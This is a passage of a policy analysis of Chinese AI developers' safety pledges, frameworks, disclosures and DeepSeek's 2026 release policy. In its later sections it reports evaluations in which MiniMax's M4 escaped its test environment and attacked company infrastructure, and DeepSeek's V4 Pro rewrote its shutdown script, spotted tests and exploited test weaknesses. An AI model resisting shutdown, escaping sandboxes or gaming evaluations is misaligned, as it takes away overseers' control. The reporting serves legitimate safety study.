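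Z.ai has had the longest to comply, but the Future of Life Institute, using evidence up to 3 June 2026, found that it still had no published framework. The institute's reviewers gave Z.ai a D− for safety frameworks, and the institute attributed the company's rating largely to Chinese regulation. The reviewers did find some of what a framework would normally describe, including arrangements for responding to incidents and for limiting the risks of models used inside the company. But without published thresholds, nobody outside Z.ai can tell what test result would make it hold a model back.

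Z.ai still trains frontier models. CAISI (2026) judged that its GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released in June 2026. GLM-5.3 followed in August, and Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that it came close to the leading American models on cybersecurity tasks. Z.ai spent two extra weeks on safety evaluation before releasing the weights, according to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026). None of the company's published rules required the extra evaluation, and the company had no public standard for passing or failing it.

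The commitments cover only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so Z.ai could argue that it is several months behind and has no such models. That would contradict its own figures, which put GLM-5.3 level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, as IT之家 reports. Cohere and NAVER published frameworks even though few people would place them at the frontier.

METR named MiniMax among the signatories without a framework in early 2025, and the company appears to have published none since. It too is still at the Chinese frontier, with its M4 model. *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that MiniMax has withheld some of M4's capabilities from the general release. This is a real restriction, but it applies to one model, and MiniMax committed to having a policy in place before a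 model is built.

01.AI has published no framework either, and it has probably stopped competing at the frontier. It was one of six Chinese start-ups that the press called "tigers" in 2024. According to youngju.dev (2026), a personal blog and a weak source, only about four of them were still competitive in May 2026. That estimate fits the usual list of nine leaders, which includes four of the tigers (Z.ai, MiniMax, Moonshot and StepFun) but not 01.AI. If 01.AI no longer trains frontier models, its missing framework matters much less than the other two.

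DeepSeek, which never signed the Seoul commitments, has published the Chinese document closest to what they require. The document, released on 3 December 2026, summarises a policy with risk tiers and red lines, under which DeepSeek will not release a model if the risk is unacceptable. As 刘 describes it, the policy governs release, whereas the commitments also cover stopping development. Even so, DeepSeek has told the public more about when it would withhold a model than any of the three Chinese signatories has.

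### How the other signatories compare

Companies elsewhere have broken the same promise. Sorting METR's list from early 2025 by home country gives the following:

| Home | Signatories | Framework published | Partial document | Nothing published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11 | 9 | 1 (IBM) | 1 (Inflection AI) |
| China | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 (Zhipu, MiniMax, 01.AI) |
| Elsewhere | 6 | 3 | 1 (Samsung) | 2 (Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute) |

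IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices, but neither document is a plan for severe risks from frontier models.

Eight of the twenty signatories therefore lacked a proper framework. If nationality made no difference, the chance that three companies picked at random would all come from those eight is about 5 per cent, so the Chinese record looks worse than chance would explain. But six of the nine signatories outside the United States had no proper framework, and three picked at random from those nine would all lack one about 24 per cent of the time. With so few companies, it is hard to tell whether the problem is specific to China or common to signatories outside the United States.

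The four companies that joined in February 2025 make a fairer comparison, since each had only days before the deadline. By about March, METR's list of published frameworks included Magic and NVIDIA but not MiniMax or 01.AI. MiniMax has now had nearly two years to publish one. NVIDIA has far more staff for this sort of work than a start-up does, but Magic was a start-up, like MiniMax and 01.AI.

Mistral is the best evidence against the view that the failure is specific to Chinese companies. Like Zhipu, it signed the commitments in May 2024, and it had still published nothing when the Future of Life Institute closed its evidence in June 2026. It also received the lowest overall score of the nine developers compared, three of which are Chinese.

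The American companies have done much better at publishing frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded the twelve published frameworks on 65 criteria borrowed from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, because it was unclear what they committed each company to do. The Future of Life Institute criticizes even the fuller, updated versions for sometimes lacking numerical thresholds, independent audits and a clear statement of who decides. It also finds that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do. The Seoul text has no exception for competitors, so a company that adds one still meets its duty to publish but weakens the promise its framework was supposed to contain.

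Law also explains some of the American effort. According to the institute, the leading American developers updated their frameworks as compliance deadlines in the United States and the European Union approached. Legal deadlines explain the recent updates better than they explain the first versions, all of which existed by about March 2025.

The organisers of the Seoul summit had reason to doubt that developers would keep their commitments. At Bletchley, four major developers had agreed to let their systems be tested before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a report from late April 2024 that three of them had not yet given the British institute the access they had promised. A month later, the British government was collecting signatures for a more demanding pledge in Seoul.

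### Why so few Chinese companies signed

Singer reports that the organisers invited Chinese companies in the lead-up to the summit, once it had become clear that a pledge without China, the second frontier AI power, would be of limited use. This suggests that the companies joined the process late and had little say in the text. A large company might well refuse to approve a promise about halting development with only a few weeks to consider it. But the late invitation can explain only why a company did not sign in May 2024. The list stayed open, MiniMax and 01.AI joined nine months later, and Alibaba and DeepSeek had still not signed after two years.

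The political difficulty of signing is a more durable explanation. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) lists ten countries and the European Union as supporting the leaders' declaration, but not China. China also did not join the ministers' statement that 27 countries and the EU agreed to the next day, as the law firm Freshfields noted. A Chinese company that signed in Seoul therefore went further than its own government. The commitments made this more awkward because companies were supposed to take advice on thresholds from their home governments "as appropriate".

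Large companies that depend on official goodwill may have felt this more than start-ups, which could explain why only start-ups signed. But start-ups also had more to gain from foreign recognition, so the pattern doesn't prove that anyone feared Beijing. China had signed the Bletchley declaration, and Singer says it often praises it, so it was not hostile to the summits as such.

Singer puts more weight on a preference for domestic pledges. In China, an idea about governance lasts longer if officials can trace it to Chinese origins, and China launched the Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before it signed the Bletchley Declaration. Seven months after Seoul, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Zhipu, signed the AIIA commitments, some of which use the same language as the Seoul commitments. The companies would probably not have signed if they objected to safety promises in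 general.

They may still have objected to the strictest part. The Seoul commitments centre on red lines and what a company does when it reaches one. Singer suggests that red lines could look too restrictive when Beijing wanted to show that it was embracing AI. Red lines also fit poorly with an open-weight strategy. *Zhipu's founder makes the case for open frontier AI* (Popa, 2026) reports Tang Jie's argument that AI security comes from openness, not barriers. A company that holds this view has less reason to write down the conditions for keeping a model closed, even if it has already promised to.

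Lack of interest is the weakest explanation, at least for Z.ai. The company answered the Future of Life Institute's survey, which xAI and Mistral did not. Zhang, its chief executive, also signed the October 2025 open letter calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. No one in the corporate leadership of Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind signed it. Signing an open letter requires no staff and discloses no test results, which may explain why he endorsed a ban while Z.ai did not publish a safety framework.

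A preference for domestic pledges and a dislike of red lines probably explain most of the missing signatures. The two are hard to separate because the domestic alternative was also the easier one. DeepSeek's policy includes red lines, which the company would have had little reason to publish if it had mainly objected to them, so its absence from the Seoul list may have had more to do with a preference for domestic pledges. But it published the policy two and a half years after Seoul, when its models were far more capable, and it could have changed its mind.

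## The pledges Chinese companies made at home

Chinese developers were much more willing to sign a pledge that came from China. On 24 December 2024, 17 companies endorsed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025). The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA) organised the pledge. It works closely with the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), one of the industry ministry's think tanks, and CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, is also the alliance's secretary-general. The alliance has 1,439 member organisations, and a former vice-minister of industry chairs its strategic committee, according to SESEC's *China’s Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance 16th Plenary Meeting in 2026* (2026), an account by a European project that follows Chinese standards.

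Seven of the nine developers that analysts usually count as China's leaders signed the AIIA commitments: Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Tencent, Z.ai and ByteDance (through its cloud business, Volcano Engine). The other two, Moonshot and StepFun, have signed neither this pledge nor the Seoul one. The remaining ten signatories were 01.AI, Huawei, Ant Group, SenseTime, iFlytek, Megvii, Fourth Paradigm, the security company 360, China Mobile and a subsidiary of China Telecom. Some of these train large models, but few people would call the telecom companies frontier developers.

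### The six promises

AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024), an archived English text, contains six promises. Each company promises to put a leader in charge of safety and create a specialised team to assess risks. It also promises to set "realistic safety risk baselines", specify how it will find and reduce risks throughout a model's life, and take suitable precautions when it releases open-source models.

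The next promise is to have experts attack a model to find weaknesses, a practice called red-teaming, before releasing or updating it. For large models, the tests should focus on general understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and on performance in fields such as healthcare, finance and law.

Two promises cover security. Companies promise to guard their training data against poisoning (the planting of false or malicious material), encrypt business data and control access to it. They also promise to monitor the hardware and software that run their models, regularly try to break into their own systems, and prepare a response to incidents.

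In the last two pledges, companies promise to tell the public about a model's capabilities, limits and possible risks, and to do research on frontier safety. The research pledge mentions bias, discrimination and "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) and robots.

### Where the text departs from Seoul

Singer, writing a month after the signing, thought the Seoul commitments had directly inspired the Chinese ones. The two sets have similar headings but differ more in their details.

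| Subject | Seoul commitments | AIIA commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams | Assigned roles and sufficient resources | A named leader and a specialised team |
| Red-teaming | By insiders and outsiders, for severe and novel threats | By experts before each release or update, with no mention of outsiders or severe threats |
| Transparency | A published safety framework, public reports on models, and more detail for governments | Public information on safety measures, capabilities, limits and risks |
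| Security | Protection of unreleased weights, including against insiders | Protection of training data, user data and infrastructure |
| Open-source releases | No specific duty | "Appropriate" safety measures |
| Risk thresholds | Levels of severe risk that would be intolerable, with reasons and examples | Baselines that each company sets for itself |
| Duty to stop | No development or deployment if safeguards cannot keep risk below the threshold | None |

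Red-teaming can mean different things under the two pledges. A Seoul signatory looks for severe harms, such as help with a biological weapon, but an AIIA signatory could keep its promise by testing only whether a model gives sound medical or legal advice.

The Chinese baselines are the closest equivalent to Seoul's thresholds, but a baseline can be any minimum standard, such as a maximum rate of forbidden answers. CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a report on AI safety governance in industry, gives some idea of how Chinese companies understand such limits. It cites Alibaba as an example of a company setting red lines, with compliance points on personal information, content, model safety and intellectual property. For limits on frontier risks, it cites OpenAI, whose framework lets it deploy only models that it rates at medium risk or lower. Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent and China Mobile helped with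 the report, so CAICT could presumably have cited a Chinese threshold for frontier risks if one of them had wanted to offer it.

Several Seoul duties have no counterpart in the AIIA text. Chinese signatories did not promise to publish a safety framework by a set date, to monitor how close a model is to a dangerous threshold, to bring in outside testers or to reward outsiders who report flaws. Most importantly, they did not promise to stop developing or releasing a model if its risks were too high. A company could arguably keep all six promises even if it discovered that its model helps untrained people make a pathogen, described the risk in the model's documentation, added a weak safeguard and released it.

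The UK and Republic of Korea governments also had companies promise to help users recognise AI-generated images and sound. The AIIA text omits this promise, but the omission is harmless because Chinese law has required conspicuous labels on synthetic content since the deepfake rules of 2022.

The Chinese pledge is more demanding in other respects. Singer considers its requirements for data and infrastructure more comprehensive, and its provision on open-source releases has no equivalent in the Seoul text. The Seoul commitment on security protects weights that a company keeps private, so it is of little use once the company has published them. The Chinese provision addresses the right problem for developers that publish their weights, like DeepSeek, though almost any measure could count as "appropriate".

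### A safety association without developers

Seven months later the pledge reappeared under the name of a new body, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). The association had made its debut in February 2025 at a side event of the Paris summit, as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes that Britain, the United States and others had created. *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces it to a group of well-connected Chinese experts who wanted to take part in international discussions of AI safety after the Bletchley summit. In July 2024 the Communist Party's leadership called for an AI safety supervision system, and several groups in Beijing and Shanghai then put themselves forward as the national institute. They formed a coalition, so the government did not have to choose between them.

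Concordia AI lists eight founding members, none of them a big commercial developer. Three are academic: Tsinghua University, Peking University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation. Three are research laboratories: the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute. The other two are think tanks under the industry ministry: CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development.

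The association's prominent figures include Andrew Yao, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist who has warned that advanced AI could eliminate humanity, and Xue Lan, an adviser to China's cabinet. Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs, has been its main public voice. But in October 2025 AI Frontiers found that it had no dedicated staff, no budget of its own and no website in Chinese. Its Chinese name accurately describes it as a "network". Some members test models, but the association itself mainly represents China in discussions abroad.

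On 26 July 2025, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, CAICT and three other institutions presented the *China AI Security and Safety Commitments Framework*. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) reports that the first five promises were unchanged. The sixth now included preventing risks in "frontier fields" and assessing the misuse of AI in high-risk settings, without specifying the fields or settings. A new seventh promise committed companies to taking part in international discussions and sharing their experience of assessing and reducing risks.

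Concordia AI sees slightly more emphasis on frontier safety in the new text. That is right for misuse, but the text became weaker on loss of control because the revision removed the reference to uncontrollable agents and robots. The revision also added no thresholds. This was a choice, or at least not an oversight, since CnAISDA's founding document had called for early warning thresholds for AI that might threaten humanity, and Shanghai AI Laboratory, which helped present the new text, published a framework with red lines at the same conference.

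### What the signatories reported

CAICT followed up on the original pledge by asking signatories to report by 15 March 2025 on matters such as the structure of their safety teams and the data they used for tests. It also encouraged them to share their methods for evaluating risk and pointed to OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety frameworks as references.

By July, 18 companies had contributed to a public website with 43 examples of practice, covering team structures, risk baselines, red-teaming and emergency response. The phone makers Honor and Vivo, the telecoms manufacturer ZTE, and the security companies Sangfor and Qi An-Xin had also signed by then, bringing the total to 22. Most signatories had therefore reported on their practices within seven months of the original pledge.

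The companies had reported little. If each of the 18 had described one practice for each of the six promises, there would have been 108 practices, not 43. The site presents the 43 as common practices, so one entry may stand for several companies, but this also makes it harder to tell which company does what. Concordia AI called the disclosures "relatively generic" and found little detail about individual companies. The examples elsewhere in CAICT's report tend to involve conventional security. iFlytek, for instance, audits the code of its training platform and tries to break into it, which would make sense for any software company.

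CAICT proposes verifying the reports through controlled trials and cooperation with third parties. It already runs a safety testing programme, and in February 2026 it added deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse to the programme's scope, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*, although the tests it then announced for the first half of the year covered only some of these additions. CAICT has so far published its results without naming the companies, so their peers may learn that some models do badly but can't tell which companies to press for improvement.

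Even basic facts about a company's commitments can be hard to establish from outside. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) listed Z.ai as having published a safety framework and still putting it into effect. In its July 2026 index, the institute found no such framework.

### The agent pledge of 2026

In early February 2026, 13 Chinese companies signed a separate set of commitments on the safety of AI agents, again under the alliance's leadership. The general pledge had dropped this subject in July. Fewer companies signed the agent commitments than the general pledge.

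It came as the state was taking up the same subject. At the alliance's plenary meeting on 3 February, an official from the industry ministry asked for stronger self-regulation, and Yu made it one of five priorities for the year. Two days later the ministry's vulnerability database warned of security risks in OpenClaw, an AI agent that was spreading quickly in China. The national cybersecurity emergency team issued a warning in March, and so did the Ministry of State Security, in a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual". By the end of April, China's main standards committee for AI safety, known as TC260, had published a 90-page report that identified 11 threats from agents and proposed eight new standards.

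The pledge and the official response came so close together that it is hard to tell what the pledge itself changed. But the alliance also collected good practices from cloud providers and tested their platforms, which gave it a role in the response that promises alone would not have.

### Whether DeepSeek withdrew

AI Frontiers describes DeepSeek as "conspicuously absent from the second round of commitments", meaning the text of July 2025. If DeepSeek had declined to renew its promises, that would be serious, because it was then China's best-known developer and had signed only seven months earlier. The counterargument is that there was no second round to sign, because the July text was the alliance's plan for future work, and that DeepSeek was among the companies that had just reported on how they were keeping the original pledge.

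The documents mostly support the reply. Secrss (2025), a Chinese security news site, carries CAICT's announcement with the full text, in which "members" of CnAISDA launch the commitments and no company is listed as a signatory. If absence from this text meant withdrawal, Alibaba and Tencent would have withdrawn too. Nobody seems to have left by January 2026 either, since CAICT still gave the number of signatories as 22, the sum of the original 17 and the five newcomers.

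The July text is written as a pledge and includes a promise to treat it as a code of conduct, so "work plan" does not quite describe it. CAICT also said it would work with "signing companies" to carry it out. It is unclear whether any company has accepted the two changes, on misuse and international exchange. DeepSeek probably did not withdraw from anything, but the 22 signatures are for the 2024 pledge and are weak evidence of support for the newer promises.

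### The rules around the pledges

American and Chinese pledges are also hard to compare because Chinese companies make theirs on top of a good deal of regulation. Before offering a generative AI service to the public, a company must complete a safety assessment and register the service with the authorities, so it needs the state's agreement whatever it has pledged. It must also label what the service produces. CAICT describes registration, assessment and enforcement campaigns as the core of the Chinese system. But Singer and colleagues find that the safety assessment concentrates on preventing politically sensitive content, and a model could pass it and still be good at designing malware.

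The *AI Safety Governance Framework* covers broader risks. TC260 first published it in September 2024 under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. The second version, published a year later, grades risks on five levels, from low to extremely serious, based on how intelligent a system is, where people use it and how widely, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. The framework does not bind companies, but the Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggests that it could preview technical standards and perhaps regulations. Concordia AI covered version 3.0 in September 2026, shortly before a meeting between Xi and Trump, and reported in the same month that the regulator had flagged loss of control and the use of AI in biology as risks.

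Yearly updates of this kind let the regulator steer companies without new laws. According to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, the regulator has grown cautious about binding rules after its measures on generative AI. It still issues them for narrower uses. In April 2026, it and four other agencies banned virtual partners for minors but softened other parts of the same regulation to companies' benefit.

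The ethics-review rules of 2 April 2026 come closest to turning a pledge into a legal duty. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) reports that the industry ministry and nine other institutions now require companies, universities and research institutes to have AI ethics committees, which review projects before they go ahead. An earlier draft asked for committees only "where conditions permit". Some high-risk projects need a further expert review. The AIIA commitments already called for companies to set up safety teams, but no company had promised to let its team block a project. The rules are stronger than the pledge on this point, although a review at the start of a project cannot reveal what a model will be able to do after training.

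A general AI law is further away. Three groups of legal scholars have proposed drafts, and one group wants developers of the most capable models to monitor for "extreme safety risks" and prepare for emergencies. Officials have announced plans for legislation, but two articles in state media in April 2026 argued against a unified law, one on the ground that conditions were "not ripe". China has so far preferred to add AI provisions to existing laws, and Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* notes that one such revision created no new binding obligations for developers. Chinese companies still have neither a common pledge nor a specific law on thresholds and the duty to stop.

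### Self-regulation or state policy

The pledge is probably better described as co-regulation, in which industry and government share the work of making and upholding rules, than as self-regulation. The ministry's think tank drafted the pledge, collects the reports, runs the tests and helps to write the standards, and it is now considering a service centre for ethics reviews. But governments also collected the signatures in Seoul, and the White House organised the American commitments of 2023. Chinese companies face no official penalty for breaking the AIIA commitments, so on paper the pledge is as voluntary as the American ones.

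Singer argues that official backing gives the promises weight. Chinese industry initiatives usually follow government priorities, and the alliance's recommendations and a joint pledge from 2019 and 2020 formed the basis for legal rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A company that expects the new promises to become law too has a reason to comply early. Similarly, American nuclear operators took their own institute more seriously because it could go to the regulator.

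Z.ai, MiniMax and 01.AI signed both pledges, so they offer a rough test of Singer's argument. All three missed the Seoul deadline for a safety framework, which nobody in Beijing had asked them to meet. When CAICT asked for reports on the domestic pledge, 18 companies answered within months. This fits the argument, but the tasks were very different. Summarising a few existing practices is quick, whereas a safety framework commits a company to giving up a product in some circumstances. The earlier pledges are also weaker evidence than they seem, since the alliance may have worked on algorithms and deepfakes because it knew that regulation was coming.

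The argument against state backing is that if companies follow the pledge because the ministry cares about it, they will follow it only as far as it serves official priorities, which have been data security, content and economic growth. The ministry can also change the text without a visible decision by the companies, as its think tank did in July 2025. This makes the pledge hard for a foreign competitor to rely on. Google could not be an equal member of an alliance guided by China's industry ministry, report a breach to it or expect it to act. Alibaba would also struggle to offer Google a common threshold for dangerous models, because its own industry body had twice left thresholds out.

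Chinese companies do have some freedom to act on their own, as Z.ai's signature in Seoul showed. City News Service's *Open source safety initiatives unveiled as AI agents enter everyday business* (2025) reports that CAICT has also worked with foreign bodies, launching principles for open-source safety with Ant Group, a United Nations agency and the British Standards Institution. This is some evidence that a state-backed pledge can extend beyond China, though the article names no American developer among the partners.

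State backing seems to make Chinese companies more likely to keep the promises in the pledge, but also to limit which promises it includes. The limits matter more to American rivals because the pledge has no promises about dangerous models. A Chinese developer can still adopt stricter rules, and DeepSeek's December 2026 policy includes the red lines that the common pledge lacks.

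## What Chinese developers have published and withheld

Chinese developers have published safety test results for very few of their models. SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, reviewed 857 models that the nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that 31 of them, or 3.6 per cent, had a published result that SemiAnalysis could match to the specific model. Nine models, or 1.1 per cent of the total, had such a result by launch. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813. The remaining 13 presumably had some safety disclosure but no result for the specific model.

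The figure of 3.6 per cent makes the companies' record look a little better than it is. Thorbecke describes it as the share of releases "accompanied by a published safety report", but 22 of the 31 results appeared only after the launch. A late result can still warn users, but nobody can use it to object before the release.

### Reading the SemiAnalysis count

SemiAnalysis counted publications, so its count leaves out tests that companies didn't publish. There are probably many, because Chinese law requires safety assessments. CAICT also tests models, and ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* notes that CAICT works with the AIIA to get companies to take part. The low count is therefore poor evidence that Chinese developers don't test their models, but much better evidence that their competitors can't learn from the tests or press them over the results.

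The 857 releases average about 95 per company, or roughly 17 per company a year. No company builds that many frontier models, so most of the releases must be small, specialised or slightly revised versions. A developer that tested its flagship thoroughly and published the results, but published none for nine small variants, would have a disclosure rate of 10 per cent even though it had reported on the model most likely to be dangerous.

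On the generous assumption that one release in ten was a flagship and all 31 published results were for flagships, about 36 per cent of flagships would have a result, and about 10 per cent would have had one at launch. That is ten times the headline figure, but nearly two-thirds of flagships would still have no published test. The count also goes back to 2021, before system cards were common anywhere, so it mixes recent practices with older ones.

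There appears to be no comparable count for American developers, so it is hard to know how unusual 3.6 per cent is. A fair count would have to include the minor releases of Google, Meta and Nvidia as well as the flagship models of Anthropic and OpenAI. The American percentage might be lower than the leading companies' long system cards suggest.

Outsiders can fill some of the gaps. Z.ai reported no results for GLM-5.2 on agent security, a model's ability to resist instructions that an attacker plants in the material it reads. CAISI ran its own test, which placed attacks in emails, calendar events and documents. It used the most effective of 31 publicly known attacks for each model and task, and measured how often the model did what the attacker wanted.

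### The restricted releases of 2026

In the second half of 2026, several leading Chinese companies began publishing more about their models while releasing less of the models themselves. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* describes openness as a gradient, from models that only the developer can use to models that anyone can download. The new releases moved towards the closed end, by different amounts and in different ways.

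Tencent's main contribution was the 81-page system card for Hy4, which includes third-party evaluations of frontier risks. Thorbecke credits Tencent with being the first major Chinese AI company to publish such evaluations. Some of the card may be padding, but readers can compare it with an American system card. That comparison is impossible for nearly all of the 857 models in the SemiAnalysis count.

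Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for security reviews and then released them in stages. A staged release gives a developer time to see how people misuse a model before the release is complete, but this is of little use unless the developer is willing to cancel the last stage.

Moonshot reduced the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro, but the model still beat every other model on Artificial Analysis's test of work in a computer terminal. Attacking software and writing it take overlapping skills, so the reduction could have made the model worse at coding, which is one of the things Moonshot's customers pay for. The test result suggests that either the reduction was narrow or Moonshot found a way to make it without much damage.

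Alibaba added new guardrails to its latest flagship model and kept a more powerful version closed. Guardrails are filters and other controls that a developer puts around a model on its own servers.

MiniMax was the most forthcoming about what its model could do. Ma reports that, according to the company's own tests, M4 broke peer-reviewed cryptographic schemes that nobody was publicly known to have broken, and found and patched serious, previously unknown flaws in open-source software. It also chained vulnerabilities to escape from its test environment and attack MiniMax's own infrastructure, which led the company to strengthen its internal security. MiniMax restricted some of M4's capabilities in the general release and said it would provide them separately to a limited set of approved research institutions in China.

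Anthropic had already restricted access to Mythos, a model that, according to the Future of Life Institute, found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities across nearly every major operating system and browser. In explaining why most people could not use their models, Anthropic and MiniMax also advertised them, and sceptics can fairly ask whether either model was as dangerous as its developer said. MiniMax's account will be harder for foreign researchers to check, because only Chinese institutions can use its model's full capabilities.

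Neither Thorbecke nor Ma mentions a similar step by Baidu, ByteDance or StepFun. Counting DeepSeek, six of the nine leading Chinese developers have made the change.

### DeepSeek hires an outside tester

DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI to assess V4 Pro 0813, the August version of DeepSeek's main model. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) states that Concordia AI was in charge of the tests from design to interpretation, that DeepSeek had no say in the findings, and that the two had fixed the fee beforehand, so it did not depend on the results.

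These terms remove the most obvious conflicts of interest. But DeepSeek still chose the tester, and a tester that hopes for more work has a reason to soften its criticism. This concern also applies outside China. In December 2025, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute complained that AI companies' external reviewers were not truly independent. The best evidence of Concordia AI's independence is that it published several results unfavorable to DeepSeek.

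Concordia AI tested the model through its API, without access to its inner workings. The tests covered cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, with and without additional guardrails. Concordia AI compared the model with DeepSeek's April version, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

In all five areas, V4 Pro's dangerous capabilities were below those of the best open-weight and the best proprietary models. It could help a user find and exploit software flaws, but it could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. It beat human baselines on some biology benchmarks and might help an untrained person with laboratory problems or with interpreting DNA sequences. Its chemistry knowledge was substantial, though less than that of the strongest models. Its attempts at covert manipulation were easier to spot than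 its predecessor's. It avoided persuading people on harmful topics more often than its predecessor did, but clearly less often than the other models.

V4 Pro's safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100 when Concordia AI used jailbreaks (prompts that try to get around a model's safety training) and adapted them as it went. Guardrails improved the results by 18 to 47 points, with the largest gain in biology. With guardrails on, V4 Pro was at least as safe as comparable open-weight models, but anyone who downloads the weights gets the model without them.

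In the most alarming result, V4 Pro rewrote its shutdown script in 40 per cent of the relevant cases without guardrails and in 12 per cent with them. Concordia AI advises caution about these figures because the model often recognised that the shutdown benchmark was a test. A model that spots a test might behave better than usual, or it might treat the scenario as fiction and behave worse, so the true rate without guardrails could be higher or lower than 40 per cent. V4 Pro also tended to look for shortcuts by searching for answers directly or exploiting weaknesses in the test environment.

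Concordia AI published these results in late November, more than three months after the date in the model's version number. SemiAnalysis would have classed them as late. The results could serve as a warning to people already using V4 Pro, and DeepSeek could use them in developing its next model.

### DeepSeek's release policy, step by step

About a week later, on 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on systemic risk. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) describes a process that begins with four risks: cyberattacks, chemical and biological harm, harmful manipulation and loss of control. These are the areas Concordia AI had tested, with chemistry and biology combined.

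DeepSeek, which offers models through its website and API and also publishes weights for download, then considers each release channel separately. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) explains that each channel needs its own approval, so a model that is safe enough for the website may still fail as an open-weight release. The guardrails on DeepSeek's servers do not come with the weights, so the company must test any candidate for open release without those guardrails. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) notes that people who download the model could run it the same way.

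For each risk, evaluators ask what the model can do, whether it is inclined to do it, and whether the safeguards in that channel reduce the danger to an acceptable level. 刘 highlights the question of inclination. A model that can deceive people but shows no tendency to do so is a different case from one that deceives them unprompted.

DeepSeek next compares the model with the strongest open-weight models and the leading closed models available through an API. Based on this comparison, it places the model in one of three tiers for each risk.

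| Tier | The model's capability in a risk area | Conditions for releasing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The standard safety assessment |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | Red-line analysis, safeguards, consideration of a phased release, and committee approval |
| L3 | Equal to or above the frontier | No release unless red-line analysis finds a safety margin that DeepSeek records internally; committee approval |

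A red-line analysis examines how close the remaining risk is to a level that DeepSeek considers intolerable. At L2, the company must prioritize safeguards that still work after release, which in practice means changing the model itself, since server filters don't help. DeepSeek also has to estimate how severe and how likely each harm is, how uncertain the estimate is, and how much the release would add to existing risk, both by itself and cumulatively. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, the release does not go ahead. According to *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (魏, 2026), the company may instead pause, use a different version or remove the dangerous capability.

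Approval comes from a new ethics committee of at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*. Members come from management and from the security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and the committee may invite outside experts when necessary. DeepSeek also promises to keep the teams that evaluate safety independent of those that manage releases. Still, some members will work in departments that want the product released, and the policy does not guarantee a seat for anyone from outside.

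Each new model will come with a model card, which is similar to a system card but shorter. The card will confirm that DeepSeek assessed the model under the policy. It must name the risks covered, summarise the results, including those of outside tests, and give the reasons for release. It must also describe the training data, which DeepSeek has been reluctant to discuss. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* gave the company a score of zero for disclosing how it acquires its data.

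DeepSeek has promised to disclose much less of the reasoning behind its decisions. ChinaTechNews notes that the company relies on expert judgement rather than fixed numerical limits and has not committed to publishing its full analyses of safety margins. If an L3 model ever passes, outsiders may learn that there was a margin but not how large it was or how DeepSeek measured it.

### Classifying an invented model

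Suppose that DeepSeek could measure each risk with a single score out of 100, and that it wanted to release a new model with these results:

| Risk area | Strongest open-weight model | Frontier | New model | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 60 | 80 | 70 | L2 |
| Chemical and biological | 55 | 75 | 50 | L1 |
| Harmful manipulation | 50 | 65 | 66 | L3 |
| Loss of control | 40 | 70 | 35 | L1 |

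The new model averages about 55, well below the frontier's 72.5, so a single overall ranking would put it in L2. But it is slightly better than the frontier at manipulating people, so DeepSeek could not release the weights unless it found a safety margin for that risk. It would also have to do a red-line analysis for cyberattacks. It could still offer the model through its website and API if the model passed the separate review for that channel. Classifying by risk area is one of the better features of the policy, because a model with mediocre general abilities can be unusually dangerous in one respect.

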